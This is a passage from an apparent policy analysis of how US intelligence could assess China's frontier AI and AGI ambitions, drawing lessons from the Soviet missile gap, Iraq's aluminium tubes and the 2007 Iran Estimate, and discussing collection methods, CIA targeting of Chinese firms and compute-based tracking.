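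China can use the same cluster of chips to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions, control robots or help the army find targets. American export controls also give China a reason to build its own chips whether or not its leaders care about AGI. To learn something about the leaders' aims, the agencies would need to know how the chips are divided. One training run on 100,000 chips would suggest quite different aims from ten companies with 10,000 chips each.

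### Signs of a change

CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI. The most useful signs that China's leaders are pursuing AGI would be costly decisions that make little sense if they mainly want AI in factories.

| Sign | Publicly reported by early December 2026 | Another possible reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the best chips go to one project | No; DeepSeek plans a very large cluster, but to run its models for users | A shortage that forces labs to pool their chips |
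| Leading labs stop releasing frontier weights | No; Moonshot released Kimi K3.1-Pro's in November | The need for revenue, or fear of misuse |
| Senior researchers move into closed institutes | No; some private labs' staff reportedly need permission to travel | Fear of espionage or recruitment by foreign companies |
| Officials treat frontier models as state secrets | In part; registration is in force and officials have discussed tougher penalties for theft | Trade bargaining, or fear of theft |
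| Leaders order officials to build AGI by a set date | No | A wish to attract talent and investment |

Beijing has so far taken steps that would make a closed programme easier, but none that would amount to one. Leaders could require travel permits and export registration because they fear leaks or because they plan a race. The labs' behaviour is evidence against a central project. Several still compete, publish and sell to the same customers, and Z.ai and Moonshot seem to have no state reserve of chips to fall back on.

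Several signs together could count for much more than one, but only if they had separate causes. Suppose each of three signs is three times as likely if there is a race as if there is not. If the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds of a race by 27 and raise a 20% probability to 87%. But one spy scandal could lead officials to hide the weights, move the researchers and tighten the law in the same month. The three signs would then count for little more than one, and the probability would rise only to about 43%.

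The final version of the export list will be an early test. If the ministries keep automatic licences for open-source releases, the rules will look mostly like a way to monitor exports and gain leverage. If they drop those licences for the strongest models, the agencies should check whether chips and researchers are being moved too.

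## How far could such an assessment be trusted?

An intelligence assessment of China's frontier AI would be most reliable on the models that Chinese labs have released, because analysts can test them. It would be less reliable on chips and data centres, and least reliable on unreleased models and the leaders' plans. Three declassified Estimates, on Soviet missiles, Iraq and Iran, show how such judgements can go wrong or mislead their readers.

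### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and many Americans came to believe it was building them much faster than the United States. American agencies forecast the size of the Soviet force in an Estimate they approved in February 1960. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection of declassified CIA histories, gives the forecasts and the true numbers, which analysts worked out later.

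| Date | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The agencies argued over whether the number would be nearer 140 or 200, so a reader could not have told from their disagreement how wrong they all were.

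The Estimate, reprinted in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, derived its missile figures without any launchers to count. It calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to damage American bomber bases and missile sites, then judged which military goal Soviet leaders would choose. It called this judgement about Soviet goals its critical feature. In April 1960 a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites and could not confirm a single operational missile outside the test range.

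Soviet boasts also misled the analysts. In June 1959 a CIA paper accepted Nikita Khrushchev's claim that the Soviet Union was mass-producing intercontinental missiles.

Satellite photographs and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, exposed the error in 1961. That September the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. They forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, when the true figure was 91. They now believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. Analysts had earlier seen the tests continue and assumed that deployment would follow.

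An Estimate on AI would repeat this mistake if it calculated how much compute China needs for AGI and assumed that Beijing would build it. But AI progress is harder to observe, because photographs can show launchers but not better training methods, so analysts who count only chips may underestimate a lab that has learned to use them better. Today's analysts do have an advantage over their predecessors, because Chinese labs publish papers and model weights, while the Soviet Union kept its missile programme secret.

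### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In October 2002 most American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) cites Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, magnets and machine tools as "compelling evidence". Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

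Experts at the Department of Energy found the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iraq far more likely to want them for artillery rockets. It cited the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis tested the tubes and their lack of effort to hide the purchases.

The rocket explanation was right. After the invasion, American investigators found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme since 1991. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry into the failure, explains that the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts had concentrated on whether the tubes could work in centrifuges and neglected the evidence that they suited rockets better. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts dismissed this as a cover story, and so built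 what the commission called "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

Analysts could easily make the same error with AI chips. A Chinese military institute that buys Nvidia chips might use them to design weapons, translate documents or forecast the weather. An analyst who assumes China is secretly racing to build AGI could also treat every Chinese speech about AI in factories as a cover story. Analysts can guard against this by asking how likely each fact would be under each explanation, as in the earlier comparison of China's possible aims.

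Inspecting the hardware would tell an analyst less here than it did in Iraq. Engineers could measure the tubes and see that they suited rockets, but the same AI chip can do all three of the institute's jobs. An analyst can sometimes learn more from a published model, because its weights may reveal which type of chip the developer used.

### Iran's halted programme

In 2005 the agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). The 2007 Estimate opened with the judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Many readers took this to mean that Iran had given up its nuclear ambitions.

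The agencies had not gone that far. *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a later CIA case study, describes a footnote that limited "nuclear weapons program" to weapon design and secret uranium work, excluding the uranium enrichment that Iran had declared. Enrichment is usually the hardest part of making a bomb, and Iran was continuing it openly. The agencies also had moderate-to-high confidence that Tehran was at least keeping open the option of developing nuclear weapons, as FAS, an American group that studies government secrecy, noted at the time.

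*The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips, 2008) called the finding a "stunning bombshell" and argued that publishing part of the Estimate had set back American efforts to contain Iran. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, defended the conclusions in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations but accepted that his own council could have framed them differently (Fingar and Bruno, *Fingar*). Twelve years later, he wrote in Stanford FSI's *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* that most commentators had seen only three pages of redacted key judgements.

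ODNI (2007) released those judgements with a text box that explained likelihood and confidence. The box could not prevent the misunderstanding, because readers were wrong about what had stopped, not about how sure the agencies were.

An Estimate on AI could mislead readers in the same way if it stated that "China has no AGI programme". That might be true of a central state project, but several private labs openly pursue AGI, and some have state investors. A safer version would include the definition in the judgement: "The Chinese government has probably not set up a central project to build AGI, though private labs are trying to build it."

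Iran's nuclear programme was easier to define and check than China's AI. Designing a weapon is recognisably different from running a civilian reactor, and international inspectors visited Iran's declared sites. No agreed technical line separates an ordinary frontier model from an early AGI, and foreign inspectors do not visit Chinese labs. Analysts would also find it hard to establish that work had halted, because a lab that stops releasing models may still be training them.

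### What each means of collection can show

The public does not know what American agencies have collected on Chinese AI. The table gives the strengths and limits of each method in principle.

| Means | Can establish | Usually misses | How a target could mislead analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | The size, power supply and cooling of data centres | Which chips are inside and what they do | Spread the chips over ordinary sites |
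| Intercepted communications | Orders, plans and internal test results | Private conversations and well-encrypted messages | Send false messages |
| Human sources | Reasons for decisions, and secret projects | Anything outside the source's own work | Plant a false source |
| Company filings | Owners, revenue and spending | Private companies' finances and side agreements | Use shell companies |
| Model testing | The minimum ability of released models | Models a lab keeps to itself | Hold back the best version |
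| Chinese-language publications | Methods, purchases and official instructions | Secret work | Publish selectively |

Satellite images can show how much electricity a data centre can supply to AI servers, but not which chips it runs. A site that can supply 100 megawatts could run about 67,000 Hopper chips at 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. It could instead run about 48,000 Blackwells at an assumed 2.1 kilowatts each, equal to 110,000 H100s. If it ran Huawei chips with half the computing power of an H100 and the same electricity use, its total would be only 33,000 H100-equivalents. These figures all assume that the building is full, and it might be half empty.

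Satellites provided clearer evidence about Soviet missiles. Bird and Bird explain that the agencies had to prove that no large force existed, which only full coverage of the possible launch areas could do. Full satellite coverage of China would not rule out a secret AI project, because a few thousand chips can fit inside an ordinary data centre.

Human sources can explain things that photographs don't show. Penkovsky reported that senior Soviet generals considered the first intercontinental missile unsuccessful and that Khrushchev was bluffing. But a bad source can do great damage. Almost all the agencies' information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission found that daily reports on one topic can look like confirmation even when they all come from the same source.

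Intercepts could settle questions that open sources leave unanswered, such as whether officials ordered Huawei to supply DeepSeek ahead of other customers, but readers outside government would normally see only the agencies' summary. Open evidence can sometimes test such a summary, as the traces in Kimi K3's weights did for part of the White House's accusation against Moonshot.

Company filings have become more useful since Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong. Model tests give firmer evidence but cover only what a lab releases. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief, warns that China runs models that are not public, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

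Chinese-language publications are the cheapest source and have produced some of the strongest findings in the field. Reuters found researchers describing distillation in their own papers, and C4ADS found restricted chips in purchasing records. Analysts need to understand both the language and the technology, because some terms, such as the Chinese term for AGI, are ambiguous.

### Spying on Chinese companies

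Companies hold much of the information an assessment needs, including factory yields, customer lists and the test results of unreleased models. On 8 September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the United States was widening its espionage against China to include such companies. He told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that Chinese firms in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets, according to Digi24's *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american. Anunțul adjunctului CIA*, which retells a New York Times report.

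Ellis argued that competition with China is economic, and that valuable information about these technologies is in the private sector, or China's nearest equivalent, rather than where political and military secrets usually are. UDN's *因應中國雙重威脅 CIA：AI半導體中企成情報目標* quotes him as saying that this was why the CIA had to expand the authority and scope of its collection.

One objection is that earlier American administrations generally separated spying for defence and foreign policy from spying for commercial gain. In 2015 the Obama administration and Beijing agreed not to engage in economic espionage, and Washington later accused China of breaking the agreement. Ellis told the New York Times that the agencies had always collected intelligence in one way or another, but that it was no longer only about tanks, missiles and submarines.

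The older distinction between informing policy and stealing for commercial gain still helps. Telling the officials who write export controls about SMIC's yield would be informing policy, while giving SMIC's production methods to an American chipmaker would be commercial theft. In May 2025 Ellis described the CIA's top priority as China, and in particular helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage", according to Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025). That could mean protecting them from theft or something more active, though he did not announce anything like passing them stolen methods. CNAS goes further and advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first.

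CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reports that China objected strongly and that the remarks raised tensions ahead of a planned meeting between the two countries' leaders. *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, argues that the United States can now call any field in which China becomes competitive a security threat, and that this gives the CIA an endless supply of new missions and a claim to more money.

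Global Times is not neutral, but an agency can be biased when it benefits from a threat looking large. The US Air Force stood to get a bigger budget if the Soviet missile force was large, and it also made the highest forecasts of that force's size.

Widening the list of targets does not guarantee access to them. Global Times repeats a claim by China's Ministry of State Security that the CIA's networks in China have suffered a "fatal blow". The ministry has good reason to discourage potential spies, so its claim is weak evidence. Ellis's public statement also gives Chinese labs a reason to guard their secrets more closely.

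### Technical staff and the DeepSeek surprise

In February 1960 the CIA had the equivalent of only 10 to 12 full-time analysts working on Soviet missile deployment. Roland Inlow, who led much of the work, thought doubling or tripling the effort would probably not speed up progress much over the next year or two. The main obstacle was a lack of evidence.

Skilled analysts could make more of a difference for Chinese AI, because so much evidence is already public. The CIA acknowledges that it needs more of them. MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reports that Ellis wants more expertise in science and technology, though he does not require a technical degree. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said that more officers must become as comfortable with code as they are with human sources. Neither official said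 how many AI specialists the CIA has or how many more it needs.

Slow purchasing makes the shortage worse. CIA Director Ratcliffe said that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months on average, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months. That is still slow for following China's frontier AI, since DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 came out less than three months apart.

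DeepSeek's R1 showed how easily outsiders could misjudge a Chinese lab. Its release in January 2025 caught OpenAI by surprise, according to The Washington Times (2025). Ellis told the newspaper that the agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets well enough. No public record shows whether they had warned officials about DeepSeek.

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that R1 exposed a much narrower gap than many had expected, and that the state of the competition rarely becomes visible until an event like this. Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because outsiders who paid attention could have seen much of this coming. A month before R1's release, DeepSeek had published a detailed report on V3, the model R1 was built on. It gave the number of chips used, the cost of the final training run, and test results close to those of leading American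 models such as GPT-4o.

Even careful outsiders get basic facts wrong. JPMorganChase repeated reports that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei's chips, but the fingerprints found in November suggest DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwells.

### Companies and politicians with a stake in the answer

The agencies depend on American companies for evidence they cannot easily get elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI see attempts to distil their models, and Nvidia knows who first bought its chips. But these companies have a stake in the assessment's conclusions. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and supports export controls, while Nvidia earns more if it can sell to China. JPMorganChase reports that leading AI firms have told the US government that trade restrictions reduce the revenue they need to stay at the frontier.

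The CIA and the companies are becoming closer. Ratcliffe has set up an office to give companies a single point of contact with the agency, and has invited the leaders of SpaceX, Amazon, Google, Dell and others to visit. These contacts may bring in expertise and early warnings. To limit the bias, analysts can ask for account records, shipping documents and raw test results, and check them against sources with different interests.

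Both sides of the export debate can put pressure on analysts, and each can use almost any finding.

| Finding | Argument for tighter controls | Argument for more sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are close behind | China will catch up if it gets more chips | Controls have failed and only cost American companies money |
| Chinese models are far behind | Controls are working and should stay | The lead is safe enough to allow sales |
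| Huawei makes few good chips | China has no substitute for American chips | American companies can win the market before Huawei grows |

The same number can support either policy, so officials may press for more convenient wording instead of a different number. For example, "only six months behind" and "still six months behind" describe the same gap. An assessment that uses a fixed measure and states a range is harder to slant in this way.

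Section 709 of the Senate's intelligence bill would increase the pressure, because the National Intelligence Council's judgement before each export licence could affect a sale worth billions of dollars.

The record on Iraq shows how hard political influence is to detect. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee requested the 2002 Estimate during a debate about going to war, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, part of a later Senate report. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure, and analysts told it that such pressure had not changed their judgements. According to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, analytical weakness alone is unlikely to explain why the agencies' findings became so much more dramatic and certain in October 2002. Both accounts could be partly right, since analysts may absorb the assumptions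 of the people around them without being told to.

Formal dissents help only if readers examine the evidence behind them. The Air Force's dissents on Soviet missiles were further from the truth than the majority view, including in September 1961, when it expected about 250 launchers by mid-1963. The Department of Energy, which had centrifuge experts, was right to dissent on the aluminium tubes. CAISI is the nearest equivalent for Chinese AI. Since its parent department also decides on chip licences, it should publish its methods and let outsiders repeat its tests.

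### Tracking the inputs to AGI

In August 2026, CNAS proposed tracking the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for frontier systems. The inputs would presumably include chips, electricity, researchers and training data. The thresholds could be results on tests of long software projects, cyberattacks or automated AI research.

Inputs can give early warning, but they are a poor guide on their own. American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force partly because they knew that Soviet factories could build it. With AI, the amount of compute needed to reach a given level of performance also changes as methods improve:

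compute needed later = compute needed now ÷ improvement in efficiency

Suppose training a model to pass a capability threshold takes 10²⁶ operations today, and efficiency doubles every year. Three years later it would take an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10²⁵, which is about the lower estimate for Kimi K3. A lab could then pass the threshold without triggering an alert that the agencies had set at 10²⁶.

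Performance tests would detect the improvement, but only after the lab released the model or someone obtained its internal results. CNAS also warns that AGI might not arrive at one clear moment, or in a way outsiders can observe. A series of specific tests would therefore be more useful than a single "AGI" threshold.

The two kinds of tracking work better together. Each year, the agencies could record how well they expect a Chinese lab's next model to perform, given the chips, staff and data the lab appears to have. If the model did much better, they would have a reason to look for a new method, hidden chips or distillation. If it did much worse, they could check whether the chips were idle, badly connected or busy serving customers, or whether the lab had kept a better model to itself.
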